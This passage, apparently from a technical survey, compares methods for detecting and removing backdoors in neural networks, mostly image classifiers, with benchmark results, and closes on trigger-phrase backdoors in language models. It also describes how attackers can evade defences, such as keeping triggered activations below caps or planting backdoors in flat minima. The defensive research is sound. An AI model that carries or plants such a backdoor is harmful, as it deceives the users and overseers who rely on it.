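Reese and colleagues also tested whether clean networks in round 11 had natural triggers like the planted ones. They optimised small patches on traffic signs, matching the size and position of the planted polygons. In poisoned networks, the optimisation sometimes recovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, the patches' success rates were similar in clean and poisoned networks, and lower than those of the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Plain black patches and random noise generally did worse than optimised patches. The researchers conclude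 that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural ones did not distort the competition's scores.

The Purdue and Rutgers researchers, by contrast, say natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. The results may differ because the networks and the searches did. The round-11 networks already had defences against adversarial examples, and the patches had to stay on the sign. The Purdue and Rutgers team tested ordinary downloaded networks, and many of the triggers could change the whole picture. Someone buying an ordinary network should probably give more weight to the Purdue and Rutgers result.

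The programme's final report, dated January 2026, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful way to detect backdoors. It also acknowledges that natural triggers make it harder to distinguish a flawed network from an attacked one. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that nothing remains. They found very little research on natural triggers in large language models, and their own experiments on natural triggers there used models with planted triggers.

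### Publishing the distances with the model

Tao and colleagues propose that developers harden a network before release and publish its class distances as part of the specification. If someone later plants a backdoor with a small trigger, the distance for the affected classes should fall well below the published value. A user could then compare a distance of 1,842 with the published value for those two classes instead of judging whether it is suspicious in general. The published distances would also show which pairs, such as the two road signs, stay close even after hardening.

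For this to work, the developer and the user would have to measure distance in the same way, so the specification would need to state the search method, its settings and the number of pictures. It would also need to give both feature and pixel distances. The user would need clean pictures of every class and enough computing power to check every pair. Small drops in distance would mean little, because the result also depends on which pictures the user chooses.

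The user also has to trust whoever published the values. A dishonest developer could invent them, or plant the backdoor before measuring and present the short distance as natural. If the developer is honest and the user only wants to know whether someone has altered the file, a cryptographic checksum takes less computation and is more reliable.

The distances would be most useful when a third party has legitimately trained the network further, because its checksum would change even without a backdoor. But harmless retraining can also shift the distances. When Tao and colleagues applied neural attention distillation to a clean VGG19, its average distance fell from 61 to 45. A user would therefore have to look for one pair of classes, or one target class, whose distances had fallen much more than the rest.

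## Removal by acting on neurons and their activations

A defender who concludes that a network has a backdoor can try to find the neurons that carry it and switch them off or limit their outputs. These methods leave most of the network unchanged, and some need only a few clean images. Without the trigger, the defender has to guess which neurons carry the backdoor, and the methods differ mainly in the basis for that guess.

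### What a trigger changes in each neuron

With the trigger, a defender could run every picture through the network twice, once with it and once without, and compare the activations. The average difference for a neuron is its trigger-activated change. Iwahana and colleagues write it as

TAC = E[f(x + δ) − f(x)]

Here f is the neuron's activation, δ is the trigger and E is the average over pictures x. The average is informative because the same trigger tends to activate the same intermediate neurons whatever the picture shows. Zheng and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 as an ideal. Removing the neurons with the largest changes can stop a backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but a real defender can't compute the changes.

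The changes a trigger causes in early layers carry forward and add up in the latent representation h. If t is the average change in h, a triggered picture gets a score of about w_k · (h + t) + b_k for class k. The attack works when t raises the target class's score above all the others.

A toy network shows how pruning changes these scores. Suppose h has four neurons. The first three respond to cats, dogs and planes respectively, and the fourth responds to the trigger. The target class is plane. The weights are (1, 0, 0, −0.5) for cat, (0, 1, 0, −0.5) for dog and (0, 0, 1, 1) for plane, and the constants are zero. The trigger raises the fourth activation from 0 to 6.

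| Picture | Activations | Cat score | Dog score | Plane score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat with trigger | (4, 1, 1, 6) | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| Cat with trigger, fourth neuron pruned | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The distance from the clean cat to a boundary in latent space is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Pruning increases the distance to the plane boundary from 3 / √4.25, or about 1.46, to 3 / √2, or about 2.12. The distance to the dog boundary stays at 2.12 because cat and dog have the same weight on the fourth neuron. Pruning therefore removes the shortcut into the target class without moving the boundary between cat and dog.

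The result is different if the fourth neuron also helps the network recognise dogs. If its weight for dog is 0.5 instead of −0.5, a dog with activations (2, 1.5, 0, 2) scores 1 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 2 for plane. After pruning, the scores are 2, 1.5 and 0, so the network misclassifies the dog as a cat. Pruning also increases the clean cat's distance to the dog boundary from 1.73 to 2.12, because the boundary moves into the region previously classified as dog.

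These are distances in latent space, unlike the class distances measured by trigger inversion. In earlier layers, methods usually prune whole channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image.

### Choosing neurons without the trigger

Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean pictures. As Wu and Wang (2021) describe it in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, the defender ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by their activity on clean pictures and removes the least active ones until accuracy on held-out clean pictures clearly drops. The defender then retrains the network to recover the lost accuracy.

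The assumption often fails. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, gave fine-pruning 500 clean pictures per class, and an all-to-one BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 still worked 89.5% of the time. They suspect that the network has no neurons reserved for the trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) report support for this in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*. They plotted the peak activation of each channel and found that some channels responded strongly to both clean and triggered pictures, so a method that removes only silent neurons will keep those channels.

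The pruning step of fine-pruning should barely move the boundaries between clean classes, because the neurons it removes are nearly inactive on clean pictures and add almost nothing to those pictures' class scores. Any larger movement would have to come from the retraining.

Adversarial neuron pruning looks for neurons that are easy to activate by changing their weights. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searched for the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most damaged the classification of clean pictures. They did this for a clean ResNet-18 and two with backdoors. At every ε they tried, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors assigned pictures to the target class, though none carried a trigger. This is probably because a backdoor neuron's output is close to zero on clean pictures, and slightly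 larger weights are enough to activate it.

The pruning method gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m of [ α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

L is the loss on clean pictures, w the weights and b the constants. The α term rewards accuracy, and the other term rewards accuracy under the most harmful perturbation. All masks start at 1. In each round, the program takes one step towards a harmful perturbation and then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds it removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, without retraining.

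A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 of these masks, so a small reference set is enough to fit them. With 500 clean pictures, Wu and Wang cut attack success to below 1% for five of six attacks on CIFAR-10 and to 3.98% for the sixth. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points. When they left out the perturbations, no mask came close to zero, so the method needs them to identify the backdoor neurons.

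The method's success depends on how strong the perturbation is. With ε at 0.4, a single step per round reduced the success of a Blend attack to 0.46%. Ten steps per round removed more neurons (296 instead of 233) but left attack success at 31.34%. Wu and Wang think that many ordinary neurons also look sensitive under a strong perturbation, so the method can no longer pick out the backdoor neurons.

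It can also damage a network that has no backdoor. When Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) applied it to a clean ResNet-18 using 1,000 clean pictures, accuracy fell by almost 19 points (*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*). They argue that a defender should check for a backdoor before trying to remove one.

Adversarial pruning makes a network more stable when its weights change, while class distance concerns changes to the input image. In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues doubt that such methods can harden an ordinary network, because it may have no compromised neurons to find.

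Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no pictures. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. For a neuron that computes w · x, this factor is the length of w, so a neuron with weights (3, 4) can amplify a change by a factor of at most five. The method removes channels with abnormally large constants, assuming that a trigger can cause a large change only through large weights. It fails when the network depends on those channels to classify ordinary pictures.

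There is more theoretical reason to expect this pruning method to increase class distances than any other. Suppose one class leads another by 3 points on some picture, and a change of size 1 to the picture can alter that lead by at most 6. Flipping the prediction then takes a change of at least 0.5. If pruning reduces the 6 to 4 and the lead stays at 3, the minimum rises to 0.75. But pruning may also shrink the lead, and this minimum can be far below the size of the change actually needed to flip the prediction.

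Reconstructive neuron pruning first trains the network to get clean pictures wrong, so that it unlearns its ordinary task while the backdoor remains. It then searches for the neurons the network needs to recover that task, and prunes the neurons that contribute least to the recovery. The recovery step rewards correct answers on clean pictures regardless of how close they are to a class boundary, so it does not push the classes apart.

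TSBD ("two-stage backdoor defence") also starts by unlearning. It then finds the neurons whose weights changed most during unlearning, prunes some of those weights, and retrains the network.

### One benchmark for all the pruning methods

Iwahana and colleagues at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT compared these methods on the same attacked networks, using six attacks (BadNets, TrojanNN, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack and LIRA) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet). Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, trained for 100 epochs. Every attack was all-to-one and poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defences that needed clean pictures were given the usual 5% reference set.

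The table gives attack success after each defence on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s. Before any defence, attack success averaged 99.71% and accuracy 93.73%.

| Attack success (%) | Fine-pruning | Channel Lipschitz | Adversarial | Reconstructive | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 33.10 | 2.67 | 6.90 | 91.38 |
| TrojanNN | 2.11 | 1.19 | 100.00 | 99.93 | 3.57 |
| Blend | 13.96 | 30.46 | 91.12 | 89.07 | 3.66 |
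| WaNet | 0.79 | 100.00 | 1.48 | 87.78 | 83.56 |
| Input-aware | 0.32 | 7.39 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 8.37 |
| LIRA | 0.24 | 3.86 | 99.93 | 90.98 | 93.77 |
| Average attack success | 19.57 | 29.33 | 49.34 | 62.65 | 47.38 |
| Average accuracy | 93.48 | 75.73 | 89.88 | 93.56 | 79.76 |

The averages don't show that a method can nearly eliminate some attacks while leaving others highly effective. Adversarial pruning, for example, cut the success rate of three attacks below 3% but left the other three above 90%. For every attack, at least one method brought the success rate below 4%, but no method did so for all six, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

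Some methods left the backdoor in place and also greatly reduced accuracy. On WaNet, channel Lipschitz pruning left an accuracy of 10.23% and an attack success rate of 100%. With ten classes, these figures are consistent with a network that assigns nearly every picture to the target class. On BadNets, TSBD reduced accuracy to 29.22%, and the attack still worked 91% of the time. Iwahana and colleagues had replaced TSBD's special retraining step with ordinary retraining because accuracy dropped too far, so this wasn't a test of the original method.

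The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. On GTSRB, average attack success was 65.36% after fine-pruning and 14.45% after reconstructive pruning. On Tiny ImageNet, channel Lipschitz pruning had the lowest attack success, 1.84%, but reduced accuracy by almost ten points. Adversarial pruning left attack success at 80.92% on the same dataset and cut accuracy from 62.16% to 36.88%. It also cut the average accuracy of the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 92.20% to 33.81%.

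Adversarial pruning did much worse in these tests than in Wu and Wang's own. One reason may be the settings, since Iwahana and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.4. The Blend triggers also differed, with random noise in one paper and Hello Kitty in the other. Iwahana and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, so they had less reason to find the best settings for each rival. But a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tune the settings against the attack either.

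Estimating the trigger-activated change more accurately does not guarantee better removal. Iwahana and colleagues measured the overlap between the neurons each method chose in the latent representation and those with the largest true changes. The neurons chosen by reconstructive pruning overlapped well on CIFAR-10, where the method removed few backdoors, and poorly on Tiny ImageNet, where it removed most of them.

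They also estimated the changes from clean pictures as part of a removal method that retrains the network. This estimate overlapped well on all three datasets. But when they used it only to choose neurons to prune, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 46.02%. Retraining after this pruning made some attacks stronger. BadNets success went from 37.74% back to 100% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.30% to 98.81% on GTSRB. Perhaps the pruning left part of the backdoor in place, and the retraining strengthened it along with the ordinary features.

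### Reversing the shift in activations

If many neurons are used for both clean and triggered pictures, correcting their activations may be better than removing them. Li and colleagues observed that a trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction for different pictures. In a backdoored ResNet-18, the trigger clearly changed the distribution of activations of a neuron just before the final layer, but the same trigger made almost no difference in a clean network.

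They analysed a simple case with two classes, whose pictures follow normal distributions centred on −μ and +μ. The trigger moves pictures of the first class by a vector s, towards the second. Each hidden neuron computes

a(x) = γ · (w · x − m) / √v + β

where m and v are a mean and a variance stored during training, and γ and β are trained constants. Suppose the trigger moves the pictures without changing their spread. The correction then replaces m with m + w · s. For a triggered picture x + s, the bracket becomes w · x + w · s − m − w · s, which is the w · x − m of the clean picture. The neuron's output is exactly what it was before the trigger.

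Li and colleagues also proved that the more of the shift a correction removes, the more likely the network is to classify a triggered picture correctly. The proof assumes that the network gets more than half of each class right, that the attack works more than half the time, and that the trigger does not increase the spread. It covers only two classes and a hidden layer without the usual nonlinear function.

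In a real network, the defender first has to detect the backdoor and recover an approximate trigger by inversion. The method stamps this trigger on clean pictures and compares histograms of each neuron's activations with and without it. It then fits a transformation to make the histograms match:

h(z) = max(min((z − μ) / σ, ω), ν)

The values μ and σ shift and rescale the activation z, while ω and ν bound it from above and below. A ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of these values to fit.

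The defender keeps both the original and the corrected network, and uses the original's classification of a picture unless it is a class that the detector has flagged as a target. In that case, the corrected network also classifies the picture, and the defender uses that result.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested six kinds of trigger, each in an all-to-one and an all-to-all attack. With 100 clean pictures per class, attack success fell to 2.25% or less in every case. For the all-to-one BadNets attack, accuracy fell from 91.22% to 90.32%, and the network gave 88.35% of triggered pictures their true label. With only ten clean pictures per class, the results were almost the same. The method mainly harms the target class, where it wrongly treated 14% of clean pictures as triggered.

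A network can still misclassify many triggered pictures after the attack success rate falls. Against SIG, the striped trigger, the correction cut attack success from 99.91% to 1.58%, but the network classified only 33.57% of the striped pictures correctly. It assigned most of the striped pictures to a wrong class other than the attacker's target. Blend was also harder to correct, with 12.83% attack success and 62.52% of triggered pictures classified correctly.

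This method can't move the boundaries between classes that the detector has not flagged, because the original network still makes those classifications. A natural trigger that changes the prediction from one such class to another will therefore work exactly as before.

### Capping activations

Matching the histograms requires an approximate trigger, which is hard to recover when the defender doesn't know what form it takes. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues look for a sign of the backdoor in the network's scores instead. For each class c, they search for the input x that gives it the largest lead over every other class:

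r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c(x) is the score of class c before the softmax. In this method, "margin" means this lead, which is a difference between scores, not a distance to a boundary. The search starts from 30 random images and needs no clean ones. The result may not look like anything recognizable, since the search can use any allowed combination of pixel values.

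Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large maximum. The trigger looks much the same on every poisoned training picture, while the real features of a class vary, so the network learns a very strong response to the trigger. Suppose the network's scores are linear, the source class leads the target by at least τ on a clean picture, and the target leads by at least τ once the trigger is added. The trigger alone must then have shifted the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. This shows that a trigger has to be powerful, but it doesn't rule out a clean class reaching the same margin.

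To decide whether the largest maximum is suspicious, they fit a distribution H to the maxima of the other classes and compute

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes. They flag the network if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a maximum at the 99th percentile of H gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086, which is not enough. One at the 99.9th percentile gives about 0.009.

On CIFAR-10, the test flagged all 30 networks with an all-to-one BadNets backdoor and identified the correct target class. It also flagged 27 of 30 networks with a class-to-class version, and four of 30 clean networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a clean class whose images all share some feature could produce the same sign as a planted backdoor.

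Once the test has flagged a network, the removal method caps every neuron's activation. It looks for the lowest caps that keep accuracy on a few clean pictures at 95% or more, while keeping the scores of those pictures close to their original values. The weights don't change. With 20 clean pictures per class, the caps reduced the success rate of the all-to-one BadNets attack from 99.9% to 1.8%, and accuracy fell by one percentage point.

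The method failed on a trigger made of a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole picture, which still worked 99.5% of the time. This trigger raises activations only slightly above their normal level, so a limit high enough for clean pictures is too high to block the trigger.

The 2023 version by Wang and colleagues keeps the term that preserves the scores of clean pictures, but it also penalizes the largest margin that the capped network can give any class. The program alternates between searching for inputs with large margins and adjusting the limits to reduce those margins. With 50 clean pictures per class, average attack success for the chessboard was 26.19%, compared with 81.77% for the group's older method. The standard deviation was 36 points, so the new version still failed on some networks. It took 274 seconds per network, up from 25 with the older method.

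An added check compares each incoming picture's margin in the original network with its margin in the capped one. If the margin drops abnormally, the defender either rejects the picture or uses the capped network's best answer other than the original one. This reduced the chessboard attack's success rate to 0.45%, although the network labelled only 67.35% of those pictures correctly. On networks without a backdoor, accuracy fell from 91.41% to 88.99%.

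An attacker who knows about the limits can train the network to keep triggered activations below them. In the strongest version that Wang and colleagues tried, a BadNets attack succeeded 53.08% of the time against the limits alone and 2.28% of the time with the extra check. This training also lowered the network's accuracy to 77.77% before any defence, which a buyer might notice.

Reducing the margins does not by itself move the classes apart. If a network halved all its scores, every margin would halve, but the boundaries would stay where they were, because equal scores remain equal after halving. The caps could still have some effect on class distance, because they limit how much a single neuron can add to a score. A small trigger patch, whether natural or planted, that relies on one very large activation might have to grow before it changes the prediction. But many natural triggers probably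 resemble the chessboard, with small changes spread over many neurons, and the caps would do little against those.

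## Removal by retraining the network

Pruning and capping leave most of a network's weights unchanged. A defender with some clean pictures can instead fine-tune the whole network by continuing to train it on them. Fine-tuning alone often leaves the backdoor working.

### Why clean pictures leave the backdoor in place

Training changes each weight in proportion to the effect of that weight on the loss. For the final-layer weight that connects neuron i to class k, this effect, the gradient, is

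(p_k − y_k) · h_i

Here p_k is the probability the network gives class k, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and h_i is the neuron's activation. If the neuron responds only to the trigger, h_i is zero on every clean picture, so the gradient is zero too, however many clean pictures the defender has. On a correctly labelled picture of a cat with the trigger added, an activation of 6 and a probability of 0.99 for the target class would give a gradient of 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, and training would quickly reduce the weight.

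Many backdoors share neurons with ordinary features, so fine-tuning does change some of the relevant weights. But it changes them only to improve the answers on clean pictures. Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write the defender's ideal objective as

min over θ of [clean loss − backdoor loss]

where θ stands for the weights and the backdoor loss is low when the attack works. Without the trigger, a defender can compute only the clean loss.

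One experiment measured the clean and backdoor losses along a straight line in the space of weights, from the poisoned network (t = 0) through the fine-tuned one (t = 1) to t = 2. It covered four attacks and used all the clean training pictures, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. For every attack except BadNets, the clean loss fell between t = 0 and t = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Beyond the fine-tuned network, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the clean loss hardly changed, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

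The proposed explanation is that the poisoned network is at a minimum of the backdoor loss, where the slope is zero. The loss therefore grows approximately with the square of the distance from the starting weights, so moving twice as far raises it about four times as much. This approximation holds only close to the starting weights.

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor if it changes the network enough, but it may also lower accuracy. In a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, a Blend attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 96.11% of the time after fine-tuning, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, reduced Blend's success rate to 4.77% by fine-tuning a similar network on about 1% of the training data, but accuracy fell from 94.11% to 87.61%.

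### Training against a recovered trigger

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune the network on correctly labelled triggered pictures, which its training data lacked. To remove a backdoor, Neural Cleanse first recovers the trigger by trigger inversion. The defender then stamps this trigger on 20% of the clean pictures, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes on the whole set. The loss is the ordinary classification loss, but on the stamped pictures it penalises the network for following the trigger.

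The recovered trigger doesn't have to look like the planted one for retraining to work. The SSBA attack hides different faint noise in each picture, which a single mask and pattern can't reproduce. Its success rate still fell from 97.86% to 0.58% in the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, probably because the recovered trigger activated many of the same neurons as the planted one.

The method fails completely if the search doesn't identify the target class. On the Blend and SIG networks, both attack success and accuracy were the same to two decimal places before and after Neural Cleanse. The most likely reason is that the detector found no suspicious class, so no retraining took place.

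A search can also return a natural trigger. Unlearning this trigger makes the network more resistant to it, but the planted backdoor remains if it depends on other neurons. A defender who checks only whether the recovered trigger has stopped working would then wrongly conclude that the network is clean.

A search can miss a class-to-class backdoor if it looks for one trigger that works on every class or starts from the wrong victim class. If an attacker has trained the network to classify triggered stop signs as speed limit signs, retraining it on a trigger found for warning signs is unlikely to correct those answers. Searching every pair of classes avoids the problem but takes much longer.

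I-BAU avoids having to choose a target class. It combines the search and the repair in one minimax problem:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner step finds the one change δ, no larger than C, that most harms classification when added to every clean picture. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed pictures correctly, accounting for how the worst δ changes with the weights. The steps alternate, so the method is not limited to the first trigger it finds.

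Of the removal objectives so far, this one has the clearest connection to class distance. If a change smaller than C can move most of a class across a boundary, the objective rewards moving that boundary farther away. But δ has no fixed target, so the training may concentrate on a few weak pairs of classes and do little to separate the others. The search also doesn't cover planted triggers that are larger than the bound C or that aren't simple additions.

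SAU searches for a separate change to each picture. It looks for changes δ that make the original poisoned network f₀ and the network under repair f give the same wrong answer:

f₀(x + δ) = f(x + δ) ≠ y

Triggered pictures have this property while the backdoor survives, because both networks assign them to the target class. SAU trains f to give pictures with this property their true label, or at least a different label from f₀'s. The retraining therefore targets mistakes inherited from the poisoned network, whereas ordinary adversarial training targets any mistake it can induce.

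### Copying the ordinary behaviour

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In neural attention distillation, the teacher is a copy of the poisoned network after fine-tuning on clean pictures, and the student is the poisoned network itself. For each chosen layer, the method squares the activations and adds them across channels to make a map of where in the picture the layer responds most. The student's loss is

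classification loss + β · Σ over layers of ‖student's map − teacher's map‖

with each map scaled to the same length. The method therefore depends on the teacher having lost the backdoor. In the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning left the SSBA attack with 74.79% success and distillation left it with 77.40%.

In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) obtain a less corrupted network in another way, which requires the poisoned training set and a few clean pictures. They train one network normally, then train a second on the first's output probabilities, after deleting the class given by each picture's label and rescaling the rest. Suppose a picture of a dog with the trigger is labelled "truck", and the first network gives truck 98%, dog 1.5% and everything else 0.5%. Deleting truck and rescaling gives dog 75%. In their test with BadNets, the true class was among the first network's top two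 predictions for more than 80% of triggered pictures, so its probabilities still contain information about the true class. The two networks then learn from each other on the clean pictures, which combines the first network's accuracy with the second's weaker backdoor.

Mode connectivity repair starts from the same two networks as attention distillation, the poisoned one and its fine-tuned copy. It trains a curved path between their weights along which the clean loss stays low:

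θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ_c + t² θ₂

Training keeps the end points θ₁ and θ₂ fixed and adjusts only θ_c, which bends the path between them. The defender then uses a network from somewhere along the path. The defender hopes that the backdoor is more fragile than ordinary accuracy and breaks down partway, but the training objective does not penalise a path on which the backdoor survives.

Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC*, start again from random weights. Their new network has the same structure as the poisoned one, so each neuron has a counterpart whose activations it can copy on clean pictures. The cloning loss is

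E[ Σ wᵢ(x) · ((f*ᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)² ]

where f*ᵢ and fᵢ are the activations of neuron i in the old and new networks, and σᵢ is the neuron's usual spread. Training combines this with the ordinary classification loss. The weight wᵢ(x) determines how closely the new neuron must match the old one on picture x, and it is the square root of two scores multiplied together. One score is high if the activation is unusually far from its average, and the other if the activation strongly affects the classification. With scores of 0.64 and 0.01, for example, the weight is only 0.08, so a neuron has to score well on both.

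MEDIC can therefore copy how a shared neuron behaves on clean pictures without copying its response to the trigger, so it doesn't have to label the neuron as good or bad. Without the importance weights, average attack success after cloning was 36%, which suggests that faithful copying also transfers much of the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on nine attacks, including two designed to defeat MEDIC. Averaging their results gives an attack success rate of 48% after fine-tuning, 41% after mode connectivity repair, 37% after attention distillation and 8% after MEDIC. Each method lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. On BadNets, all four brought attack success below 4%. The gap between fine-tuning and MEDIC was largest for one of the attacks designed to defeat MEDIC, which succeeded 94.9% of the time after fine-tuning and 4.3% after MEDIC. The gap was also large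 for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker distorts pictures of the target class, adds a patch and leaves the labels correct. That attack succeeded 89.2% of the time after fine-tuning and 16.8% after MEDIC.

The attackers in this test had trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures, a technique called data augmentation. Xu and colleagues found that this made the clean-label backdoor much harder for the older methods to remove. Some earlier removals may therefore have succeeded partly because the backdoors were weakly planted.

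Copying the old network's activations on clean pictures preserves its ordinary behaviour, including any reliance on a colour or texture shared by a whole class. There is little reason to expect these methods to move apart classes that are naturally close.

### Moving the weights out of the backdoor's reach

Other methods don't look for a trigger at all and change how the training moves the weights. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, the FT-SAM of Zhu and colleagues, minimises

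max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

where L is the clean loss and ε is a small change to the weights. The training therefore prefers a flat region, where nearby weights also give a low loss. As Huo and Wolter describe it, the idea is that backdoor neurons tend to have unusually large weights, which this kind of training reduces. FT-SAM scales the allowed change to the size of each weight, so large weights receive the largest disturbances.

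Karim and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. For a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, this eigenvalue was 573.8. Fine-tuning only the final layer lowered it to 556.1 and left attack success at 98.27%. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered the eigenvalue to 4.42 and attack success to 4.87%, but accuracy fell by seven points.

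Their own method changes only the final layer, using natural gradients. An ordinary training step treats all weights alike. A natural-gradient step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in each weight alters the network's output probabilities. The loss also has a penalty:

L(θ) + (η / 2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Here θ̄ᵢ is the original value of weight i in the final layer and Fᵢ is its Fisher value, so weights that matter for clean pictures stay close to their original values. This lowered the curvature for BadNets to 2.79 and attack success to 1.86%. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 88.32%, a smaller loss than with full fine-tuning but still considerable. Since the earlier layers don't change, every picture keeps its latent representation and only the boundaries between classes move.

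In these experiments, backdoor removal coincided with flatter minima. Poisoned networks are commonly in sharp minima, but an attacker can avoid this. Wei and colleagues used sharpness-aware training to plant backdoors in flat regions. As they increased the flatness, the success rate of a BadNets attack after FT-SAM rose from 17.74% to 54.79%, and that of a Blend attack rose from 72.71% to 91.93%.

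Their own method, Distance-Driven Detoxification or D3, follows from the experiment with the straight line. It moves the weights as far as possible from the poisoned ones while the clean loss stays below a limit ε:

max over θ of d(θ, θ_poisoned), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

In practice the program minimises −d + λ · max(0, clean loss − ε), so the penalty applies only when the clean loss exceeds the limit ε. The usual limit of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of roughly 90% for the correct class.

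The objective can be met trivially by doubling all the weights and constants in the final layer, which moves them a long way without changing any prediction. D3 therefore keeps the overall size of the selected weights fixed, so they can move away only by changing direction. It measures the distance only in the network's linear layers, because moving the weights in every layer would overfit the small reference set.

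D3 kept attack success below 3% against the backdoors planted in flat regions. It also worked with 2,500 generated images in place of real ones, which could help a defender with no trusted data. However, too much emphasis on accuracy can weaken the removal. When Wei and colleagues raised λ from 10 to 40, which emphasizes accuracy more, Blend's success rate rose from 0.22% to 23.36%.

The "distance" in D3 is between two sets of weights and does not directly measure the distance between classes. Two very different sets of weights can produce the same class boundaries, and D3's objective contains no term for the size of a trigger.

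### How the methods compare

The table gives attack success in the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Wei and colleagues. Before any defence, the attacks succeeded 96.91% of the time on average and accuracy was 91.04%. The low-frequency attack uses a smooth pattern.

| Attack success (%) | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Attention distillation | I-BAU | FT-SAM | SAU | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.48 | 1.27 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 2.28 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
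| Blend | 96.11 | 99.92 | 97.69 | 50.53 | 11.61 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| WaNet | 17.10 | 7.53 | 22.98 | 5.21 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Low-frequency | 78.44 | 1.41 | 47.83 | 44.96 | 6.89 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Input-aware | 1.72 | 0.76 | 1.68 | 27.08 | 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| SIG | 2.37 | 98.27 | 10.66 | 3.68 | 0.57 | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| SSBA | 74.79 | 0.58 | 77.40 | 3.97 | 3.20 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Average attack success | 38.86 | 29.96 | 37.20 | 19.52 | 3.91 | 1.04 | 0.46 |
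| Average accuracy | 92.09 | 90.57 | 91.81 | 87.50 | 92.46 | 89.91 | 91.93 |

All the methods nearly eliminate BadNets, but on Blend their attack success ranges from 0.22% to 99.92%. D3 and SAU differ by about half a point in attack success, which is too little to rank them, but D3 keeps two more points of accuracy. Wei and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

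The NTT benchmark, which did not include D3, is such a test for FT-SAM and SAU. On CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues found an average attack success of 2.02% after FT-SAM and 1.14% after SAU. On the German traffic signs, the averages were 34.09% and 0.09%. FT-SAM's results on the traffic signs varied by attack. It reduced the success of WaNet, the input-aware attack and LIRA to below 1%, but left TrojanNN at 43.53%, Blend at 60.78% and BadNets at 100%.

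A shortage of clean pictures per class doesn't explain the failure. On Tiny ImageNet the defender has even fewer, about 25 per class, and FT-SAM removed the same three attacks. It also lowered accuracy there by about seven to nine points in most cases, while accuracy on the traffic signs rose slightly. Perhaps the retraining hardly changed the traffic-sign networks, which would fit the account by Wei and colleagues.

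SAU removed backdoors more consistently than FT-SAM, but its accuracy was less consistent. Accuracy fell from 93.81% to 85.84% on a BadNets network for CIFAR-10, and from 93.97% to 87.08% on a LIRA network for traffic signs. With the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, average attack success was 6.46% after FT-SAM and 2.59% after SAU, and BadNets was the hardest attack for both to remove. SAU looks like the safer choice for a defender who can't test for the trigger, if the application can tolerate the lost accuracy.

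### Language models

A language model produces text, so it has no fixed set of classes to search and no class distance in the sense used for images. When a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, a backdoored model might obey harmful requests, insert a flaw into code or refuse to answer. Attack success is the share of prompts containing the trigger phrase that produce the unwanted behaviour. Searching for the phrase is hard because words can't change in small steps and the phrase could be anywhere in the prompt.

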